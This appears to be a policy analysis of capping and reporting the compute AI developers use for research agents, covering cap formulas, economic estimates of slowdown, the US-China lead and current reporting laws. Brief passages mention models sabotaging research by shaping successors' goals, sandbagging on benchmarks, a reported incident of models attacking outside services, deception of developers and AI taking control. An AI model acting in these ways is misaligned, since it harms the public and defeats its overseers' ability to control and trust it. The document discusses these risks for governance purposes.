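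The article also discusses stating the legal threshold in "effective compute", so that the number itself wouldn't have to change. This measure adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, a cap might allow 100,000 H100-equivalents at 2026 levels of efficiency. The regulator would still have to estimate g to work out how many actual chips that was, and there is no agreed method for doing so. Officials would also need a separate way to judge when better safeguards had made a higher limit acceptable.

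### Tying the cap to measured capability

Lifland and colleagues propose adjusting compute allocations to measured capability, which would avoid having to estimate g. They suggest using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, but with more emphasis on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. A cap tied to such a scale would adjust for better models as well as cheaper ones, so it would cover the research value that the formula misses.

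To stop companies from hiding what their models can do, Lifland and colleagues also suggest keeping some benchmarks private and having AI auditors search a company's research records for signs that it trained models to do badly on tests. Companies can also distort the scores by accident. Zhu found that six of the nine benchmarks he could check behaved differently for newer and older models. One would expect this if some models had seen the questions during training, which would make them look more capable than they are.

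If the rule cut the cap by a certain percentage for each additional point on a scale built from benchmarks, the size of the cut could depend heavily on which benchmarks the regulator chose. When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the distances between them did. Under two of his three methods, this roughly halved the part of the price fall that he attributed to better models. A regulator could probably still rely on such a scale if it needed to know only whether one model is better than another.

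A rule based on capability also tightens only after a company has built a better model. If auditors test models before the company starts using them for research, the delay can be short, but waiting for public benchmark scores would make it much longer. Companies would find this kind of cap hard to plan for, since a good result for one model could reduce the compute available for the next. If the cap depended on the best model in the industry, one company's success would also reduce the compute its competitors could use.

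### Limiting the age of models

Lifland and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't use a compute cap. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then get access to a new model before it helped to build the next one. Models would also take longer to become capable of sabotaging research, for instance by shaping their successors to share their goals.

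The effect of the delay depends on how fast models are improving, and nobody has to measure the rate in advance. If the compute needed to do the same work falls to a third each year, a nine-month-old model needs about 2.3 times as much as a new one. If it falls to a tenth each year, the older model needs 5.6 times as much. Lifland and colleagues note that people who doubt that AI will rapidly speed up its own development might accept this rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. Lifland and colleagues project that the rule would allow faster progress than their minimum allocations for customers and safety while models are relatively weak, and slower progress later.

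However, like Amodei's waiting period, the age limit doesn't restrict how much compute research uses, and the developer can keep improving the software that runs older models. The age limit would therefore work better alongside a cap than in place of one.

The main way to evade an age limit would be to retrain an old model and claim it was the same model. To prevent this, any further training would have to restart the nine months, even if the company was only fixing a security problem. Companies could still improve an old model by giving it better instructions or tools, which don't require training. As an alternative, Lifland and colleagues suggest banning the use of any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. They think one country acting alone could feasibly do this only if the level were fairly high.

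| Method | How companies or governments could manipulate it | Delay | How well companies can plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with g set in law | Lobby for a low g | None, but a wrong g stays until lawmakers change it | Very well |
| Formula with g based on list prices | Keep list prices high so that g looks low | Until the next price data | Fairly well |
| Revision by officials | Lobby them or block their decisions | Days to years, depending on their powers | Poorly |
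| Adjustment to capability | Hide what models can do | Until the next tests | Poorly |
| Nine-month age limit | Disguise a new model as an old one | None | Very well |

A formula with a modest g, frequent checks and an emergency power to tighten the cap would combine some of these strengths. Companies would know the maximum compute they could expect to have, but not the minimum, since the cap could be tightened.

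### Lowering a cap and raising a threshold

Progress in computing also creates pressure to raise limits, even though a regulator that wants to hold risk constant would lower a cap as each chip becomes more useful. As powerful computers become more common, a threshold that once applied only to the leading developers can eventually apply to universities and small companies, so a regulator that wants to avoid burdening ordinary users raises it. The law journal article reports that only two AI models had used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2017, while more than 200 had by the time the article was published.

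US export controls on high-performance computers followed this second pattern. In the 1990s the government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Under the rules of January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer, or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Ordinary business computers kept getting faster, and buyers could link several together to get around the limits. The government raised the limits repeatedly, and in January 2002 it announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier.

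In those six years, computers of 7,000 MTOPS had become too common to control, and American manufacturers were worried about losing sales, but the computers were still as useful for designing weapons as before. Congress tried to slow increases in the limit by requiring a 180-day wait before each one took effect, but later shortened the wait to 60 days. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

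AI companies would have similar reasons to oppose a falling cap on research, especially if each reduction needed a new decision. A formula would make the reductions easier to defend, because the cap would fall unless someone acted to stop it. A cap fixed at a number of chips loosens as running models gets cheaper, without anyone having to argue for it.

A regulator could try to satisfy both aims by setting the cap separately from the company size at which it applies, but smaller companies could then use more compute for research agents than larger ones. For example, it might apply the cap only to companies with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents and raise that threshold over time to spare smaller ones, while lowering the cap itself. If the cap starts at 100,000 and g is 3, it drops below 50,000 in less than eight months. After two years, a large developer could use only 11,100 H100-equivalents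 to run research agents, while a company with 49,000 could use them all. To prevent this, the regulator would have to bring more companies under the cap just as computing power was becoming more widespread.

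## How much a cap on compute would slow AI research

A cap slows AI research only to the extent that research depends on the compute the cap limits. A cap on the compute used to run research agents reduces the agents' labour but does not limit experiments, so its effect depends on whether a developer can make up for having fewer agents by running more experiments.

### When experiments can replace agents

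Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. An elasticity of zero means the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for each car. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, so a shortage of one makes the other much less useful. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and if the elasticity is infinite, the company can swap one for the other at a constant rate.

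Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

research effort = [γ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

E is experiment compute, L is the labour of human researchers and agents, γ is the weight on experiments, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function.

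Suppose agents supply all the labour, and the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. If a cap removes 80% of research inference compute and nothing else changes, labour (L) falls to 0.2. Research effort then falls to 20% of its former level if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, to about 45% (the square root of 0.2) under the Cobb-Douglas function, and to 60% (the average of 0.2 and 1) if the inputs are perfect substitutes.

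| How the inputs combine | σ | Effort with 80% less research inference | Effort with ten times as much research inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Complements | 0.5 | 33% | 182% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 45% | 316% |
| Substitutes | 2 | 52% | 433% |
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | 60% | 550% |

The last column shows how much research could speed up without a cap if a developer ran ten times as many agents on the same experiment compute. A cap that cut agents far below today's numbers would slow research most if the inputs are complements. If they are substitutes, a cap that only held agents at today's numbers would matter most, because it would prevent a speed-up of up to 5.5-fold. That same cap would have no effect if research needs the inputs in fixed proportions, because the extra agents would have no experiments to run.

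In practice, a developer that began with equal numbers of chips for agents and experiments could use the chips it took from agents for experiments, which would raise E to 1.8. Research effort would then fall only to 60% under the Cobb-Douglas function, and wouldn't fall at all with perfect substitutes. A cap on all capabilities research compute prevents this shift. Cutting both inputs by 80% reduces effort to 20% whatever the elasticity, as long as agents do all the labour.

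People still do much of AI research, which reduces the effect of either kind of cap. If agents supply half the labour, removing 80% of their compute leaves 60% of the total labour, and research effort falls to between 60% and 80% of its former level.

Cutting research effort can also slow progress less than proportionally, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this duplication "stepping on toes". Both that paper and Whitfill and Wu's model it by raising research effort to a power of at most 1. If the power is 0.5, cutting effort to 20% of its original level leaves progress at about 45% of its original rate.

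### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they measured how much the companies responded by using more compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

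They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, even though each unit of computing power gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions. With equal weights, an 80% cut in agents' labour would leave about 54% of research effort on the first estimate and 20% on the second, treated as zero.

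The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide compute between research and training, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently.

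Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI supplied no research labour before 2025, so their results describe human researchers. Agents may be better or worse than humans at making do with fewer experiments.

People disagree about whether compute bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Those who doubt that compute would be a bottleneck think more labour can replace experiments, because researchers can choose and design their tests more carefully or learn from smaller ones. Sceptics of the explosion reply that ideas eventually need large, expensive tests. Whitfill and Wu refer readers to a post by Tom Davidson for a summary of the debate.

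Even if labour and experiment compute are complements, research could still accelerate a lot, depending on how far the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. With equal weights, fixed experiment compute and unlimited labour, research effort could rise at most 2-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, but 16-fold if it is 0.8.

Whitfill and Wu show that if agents and experiments are complements, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. If agents and experiments are substitutes, an explosion is possible. Someone who fears one therefore probably believes that agents can replace experiments. If they can, capping the growth of agents would prevent a great deal of future research, but cutting their current compute would leave more than half of research effort in place.

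### Whether better models can sustain the acceleration

Agents also affect the speed of research by helping to produce better agents. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the algorithmic progress that comes from additional research effort
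- the research effort that comes from better models
- the improvement in models that comes from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure models on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a self-sustaining acceleration, the product of the three factors must be at least 1, so the second must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since companies launched coding agents, which makes the product only about 0.6. They think the gain per point has been rising, and they call the calculation very rough.

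Their condition assumes a constant number of chips. If the product rose above 1, a cap that froze a developer's compute wouldn't stop the acceleration, because better models would keep making the same chips more useful. The cap would still prevent the additional speedup from adding chips. It might also weaken the feedback, since Cunningham and colleagues list slow growth in inference compute as one reason better models might not contribute more to research.

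The effect of a cap also depends on how much of a developer's research budget goes to inference. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, a 1% cut in any input reduces research effort in proportion to that input's share of spending, so by about 0.1% if the share is 10%. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, an 80% cut in inference would leave about 85% of research effort if inference is 10% of research spending, and about 45% if it is half. Cunningham and colleagues list the actual share as "No data available".

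OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have been 1% or less at the start. A cap on that kind of inference in January 2026 would have restricted almost none of OpenAI's research compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the contribution of better models to research a second way, by multiplying inference's share of research spending by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. To match their figure of 9%, that share would have to be 30% to 60%, but they believe spending on inference is still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong, and they note that the factor comes from out-of-date studies of different tasks.

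### What researchers can learn from small experiments

About half of the improvements in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, so no cap proposed so far would stop them. Scher puts the corresponding total compute at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform in less than four days. A developer with 150,000 research chips could run more than 18,000 projects of that size at once.

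But counting improvements gives a minor adjustment as much weight as a major advance. Scher cites the reply from Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important innovations depend on scale, so their benefit differs between small and large training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that pre-training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Over three years, those rates compound to 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold.

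A team that could run only small experiments would therefore tend to underrate the ideas that help large models most. It would also adopt some ideas that don't work at scale, which experienced researchers cited by Scher say happens often. Barnett's finding and the reply are compatible if many good ideas take little compute to develop but a lot to confirm. In that case, a cap on large experiments and training runs would slow progress more than Barnett's count suggests, while a cap on agents' inference would not affect the large tests. Scher thinks nobody has publicly established how tightly compute limits frontier research.

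*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role. It forecasts the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its forecasting model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As support, the paper compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. This is evidence that larger training runs produce more capable models, but weaker evidence that companies would stop finding better algorithms if their compute grew more slowly.

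### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic comes closest to a direct measurement of what agents add. Its 1.9-fold figure compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

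These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would slow down if it stopped using AI in its research. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR estimated, then without AI the company would progress at about 1.18 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times, a slowdown of 38%. Across METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, the slowdown would be between 18% and 53%. If AI's share of the acceleration is below half, as Tadepalli calculates, the slowdown from 1.9 times would be less than 24%. These estimates may be too low because they leave out whatever help AI gave before October 2025. But they describe a complete ban, and a cap that let some agents keep working would presumably slow research less.

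Anthropic itself sounds more cautious. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. In September, in its system card for Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a later card, for Haiku 5.5, it gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher partly because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, Infobae reports.

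The August statement and METR's headline figure also use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR's equivalent of Anthropic's comparison is 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6 times, which is also less than double. METR nonetheless thought the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

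The 1.9-fold figure could be too high. METR notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that companies now train models on this kind of task, so better scores don't necessarily mean the models are better at research. It cites a test in which agents working on research questions from unpublished papers handled the engineering but didn't recognise when an approach had failed. If agents can replace engineers but not experienced researchers, human judgement limits how much a developer gains from adding more agents.

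METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop capabilities improving over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times about the possible bottlenecks. If research needed labour and experiments in fixed proportions, adding agents would probably lead to a shortage of experiments. But Anthropic's research compute was growing too, which may have prevented one.

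Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Regulators would need the same information to decide which input to cap.

### Estimates of the delay

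Dean and Larsen expect a 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control from people.

The paper's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% leaves it with 23% of its former research compute. If the speed of progress is proportional to compute, work that would have taken one year takes 4.3 years. If speed depends on the square root of compute, the same work takes 2.1 years, a delay of about 13 months. A one-year delay is therefore plausible if progress is only moderately sensitive to compute and the explosion would otherwise be about a year away, though other combinations of sensitivity and timing give the same delay. A company under a cap keeps its existing models and algorithms, so its capabilities don't fall along with its compute.

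Lifland and colleagues, from the same group, assume in their projections that the floors of 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. The floors leave the equivalent of 10% of compute for capabilities research, counting the benefit to capabilities from safety work. They forecast how fast AI would advance without the floors using the median parameters of two team members. The projections are therefore no better than those forecasts, and the team's median dates for automating software engineering range from 2027 to 2030.

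A simple example supports the group's own objection that a constant percentage cap causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. Suppose that, without a cap, three successive stages of progress would take 12, 6 and 3 months because each generation of models speeds up research. A cap that halves the speed throughout would double the length of each stage, so more than half of the 21 extra months would come in the first stage.

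Extra time early on still has some value. Lifland and colleagues point out that if a company can't protect its models from theft, keeping them less capable for longer limits what others can steal. A cap that began well before AI automated software engineering would lengthen the period before that point more than the period after it. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on when the danger is greatest.

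### The surge when a cap ends

The jump in research compute when a cap ends could make the most dangerous stage of AI development shorter than it would have been without a cap.

In the earlier example, a developer's fleet starts at 1 million chips and grows 2.5-fold a year. A 15% cap ends after two years, having delayed the developer's progress by one year. Its models are now as good as they would have been after one year without a cap, when it would have been using 1.6 million chips for research. But its fleet has grown to 6.25 million chips, and it can use 4 million of them for research, 2.5 times as many. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, the developer now advances about 1.6 times as fast as it would have from the same level without a cap.

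Lifland and colleagues call unused capacity of this kind "dry tinder". For international agreements, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent, by analogy with nuclear weapons. They consider this less important for a domestic cap, which they expect to provide at most a year or so of extra time if China doesn't slow down too.

Raising the cap in steps would avoid a surge only if officials still control how the cap ends. It wouldn't help if a court struck down the rule or a country suddenly abandoned an agreement.

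### A shift towards efficiency

Companies that can't get more research chips have a stronger reason to use the ones they have more efficiently. They would probably shift some effort from running larger experiments to improving efficiency.

A shortage of compute may not make research more productive, though. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that companies with little compute have no particular advantage in finding better software, since companies with more can run more experiments. Chinese developers have made some famous efficiency gains, but according to ChinaTalk, American innovations far outnumber them.

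Some efficiency gains also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so research can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of a hundred or more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as they are when optimising inference, so a cap might lead to rapid efficiency gains that later slow.

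### The US lead over China

A cap that applied only in the US would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind US companies, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't benefit from American progress, which it calls "drafting", as in cycling. Drafting includes distillation (training a model on another model's output), copying methods that American companies have already tested, and buying training data once it gets cheaper.

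ChinaTalk expects the US to keep part of its lead under such a cap, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so losing most of its compute would set the US back only a few steps. It cites IFP's estimate that the 16-to-1 American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of around 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead.

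In the earlier example, a 15% cap in the US alone reduced the advantage in research compute to 3.75 to 1. By the same reasoning, that would eventually support a lead of about six months. IFP estimates that distillation currently recovers about 6.5 months for China, half of the 13 months. The lead would disappear if distillation still recovered 6.5 months, but about three months would remain if it recovered half of the new gap. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore depends on drafting becoming less valuable as American progress slows. That seems likely, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models and methods to copy.

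US companies have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Customers can still see the code a model writes for them and the steps it took. ChinaTalk finds that China has probably gained most from drafting in coding by agents, which is also the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

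Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up even if US companies stopped improving their models. They also argue that racing ahead is a poor way to protect a lead while US companies can't keep foreign governments from stealing their models. Companies that slowed down and spent the time on security might end up further ahead when it mattered.

Lifland and colleagues propose that the US speed up again if China still gets close. The US could do that quickly only if American companies had plenty of chips to move back into research. A rule that prevented a surge by limiting those chips would therefore also make it harder to respond to China.

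## Reporting thresholds in current law and in proposals

A regulator that wanted to cap research inference compute would first need to know how much of it developers use. None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires developers to report that figure. The duties in these laws depend on how much compute a model took to train, how much revenue the developer earns or what the model can do. A developer could therefore run many more research agents without having to report the increase.

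### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also document its training compute and show the records to the Commission's AI Office on request. Neither duty covers the compute used to run the model afterwards. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post, objects that a model could come to pose a systemic risk through the compute used to run it, without a larger training run.

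Developers can also sign the Act's Code of Practice, which contains more detailed commitments. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, signatories must re-evaluate a model when changes in its training compute, inference compute or access to tools cross certain thresholds. Signatories must also update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and the Code lists an increase in inference compute as one possible cause.

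These commitments seem to concern what a single model can do. Giving a model ten times as long on each problem may make it more capable, but running ten times as many copies on separate problems may not. The developer also decides whether a change is material.

Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most models that companies use internally. But the Code requires detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market, so for a model that never leaves the company, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of its safety procedures.

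### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, became the model for the other two states. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

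Only large frontier developers have duties concerning internal use. Each must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively."

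Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are the closest thing in state law to a report on research agents, but they don't have to state how many agents the developer runs or how much compute they use. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for its disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

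New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier New York State Senate text defined a large developer by a threshold of $100 million in total compute costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers then brought the act into line with California's SB 53, replacing the compute threshold with one of $500 million in revenue.

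The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's duties, including the quarterly summaries, but gives the regulator more power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule for the summaries. Large developers must file a statement every two years that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require compute figures without a new law, though a developer might argue in court that such figures fall outside the act's purpose.

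Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must regularly send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the main addition. If Illinois later required compute figures, those auditors could check them.

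All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. In California and New York, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. The IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models attacked outside services.

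### Federal rules and bills

The US government once planned a broader reporting system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. From January 2024 the government collected this information privately under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials would have learned from the cluster reports where the largest groups of chips were, but not how many of those chips ran research agents.

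Several bills in Congress would cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries much like those in the state laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that, without prompting, had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This would cover the models that raise concerns about recursive self-improvement, but the requirement depends on a model's capabilities, not on how many copies of it a company runs.

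A third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would have to know which companies to ask, and that the bill's main penalty, a ban on deployment, applies only to models released outside the company.

### A developer that trains nothing new

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 64,000 of them for capabilities research, including 5,000 that run research agents. It finishes training a frontier model, releases it and doesn't start training another. Over the next three months it moves 45,000 chips from training to agents, so 50,000 chips run ten times as many agents on the same model.

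Those chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, perform 10^26 operations in 58 days. All three states set the threshold for a frontier model at that number of operations, but none of this compute counts as training.

| Duty | What triggers it | Whether it would reveal the extra agents |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under the EU's AI Act | Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Updated model report under the EU's Code of Practice | A material change in capabilities | Only if the developer decides that the extra agents make the model more capable |
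| Transparency reports under state laws | Release of a new or substantially modified model | No |
| State summaries of risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Only if the developer's own assessment discusses the number of agents |
| State incident reports | A critical safety incident | Only if something goes badly wrong |
| Cluster reports under the 2023 US order, now revoked | A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | No, because the developer added no chips |

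Some companies wouldn't have to submit even the quarterly summaries. A well-funded research company with no product could run 50,000 chips and earn less than $500 million a year, so it wouldn't qualify as a large frontier developer. A company that ran only models downloaded from other developers might not be a frontier developer at all.

Financial law has made more information about compute public than AI law has. Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't give the split of computing power between training and research, so readers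 can't tell from this figure how much Anthropic's agents use.

### Proposals to fill the gap

Dean and Larsen make the most direct proposal, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would publish the share of its compute that went to each type of work, perhaps every two weeks. It would also explain how it estimated those shares, give the weights it used to convert its compute into H100-equivalents, and describe a random sample of its projects outside capabilities research. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure, which would include an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

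Companies could start by disclosing their compute allocation in the frameworks that SB 53 requires. This would be voluntary, but state law would make it harder to stop quietly. A company must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false statements about whether it does. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel with stronger legal liability, such as financial reports.

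Their example disclosure wouldn't reveal the extra agents in the case above, because it combines training, experiments and agents under capabilities research, which would stay at 64% as chips moved from training to agents. A regulator could require a separate figure for research agents, since the company's logs would contain the necessary information. The disclosure should also include total compute, because when the fleet is growing, the compute used for agents can increase greatly even if its share stays constant.

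Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish a wider range of information about automated research, including how compute is split between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people, how often people review the agents' work, and how much more capable a company's internal models are than its public ones. Companies would also break down their compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research other than training, and serving customers. In the example, the share for research other than training would rise sharply, but that category also includes synthetic data generation, so readers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

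The IFP recommendation is voluntary. Fist and colleagues found that federal and state law requires almost no public disclosure of this kind, but they don't want Congress to mandate it. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that specify how models should behave. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, to place staff inside the leading companies, where they could see research projects that a written report might leave out.

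*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single standard for the risk reports that California, New York and the EU's Code already require. The paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Developers would report on the means, motive and opportunity that AI systems have to cause harm on their own and that employees have to misuse them. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the report would argue that the model was safe to use. Running ten times as many agents on the same model would require a new report only if the developer decided that the increase made the model riskier.

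Sarma and colleagues at RAND don't start from a compute threshold either. A short report could be based on the three figures they found missing, on automation, AI-directed experiments and AI-generated ideas. They also describe research agents as a security problem, because the agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one could subtly influence future models. Regulators could judge how serious a break-in might be from the number of agents with this access.

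| Proposal | What developers disclose | Who receives it | How often | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen | Compute by type of work, method, estimated error, sampled projects | The public, with a check by an auditor | Perhaps every two weeks | None |
| Fist and colleagues | Compute by task, use of AI in research, human review | Mainly the public, voluntarily | No fixed schedule | None |
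| Maheshwari and colleagues | Risks and safeguards for the riskiest internal model | Regulators, with a public summary | When a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use | None |

### Who should have to report

A regulator could require reports from a few large developers regardless of how much compute they use, or from any company that uses more than a set amount. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules based on the developer, on the grounds that a system's risks depend increasingly on the software around a model and the compute used to run it, so a rule based on the model's training will soon be out of date. US regulators already supervise whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

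Few developers would be involved. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have the necessary computing power. It lists the amount and allocation of that computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

Under a threshold based on research inference compute, a company would have to sort all its work and decide which sessions count as research just to find out whether it had to report. When California officials review the definitions in SB 53, they must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These are useful tests for a reporting threshold. Fleet size does well on all three, because a company knows how many chips it owns or rents, and suppliers and cloud companies have records of the same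 chips.

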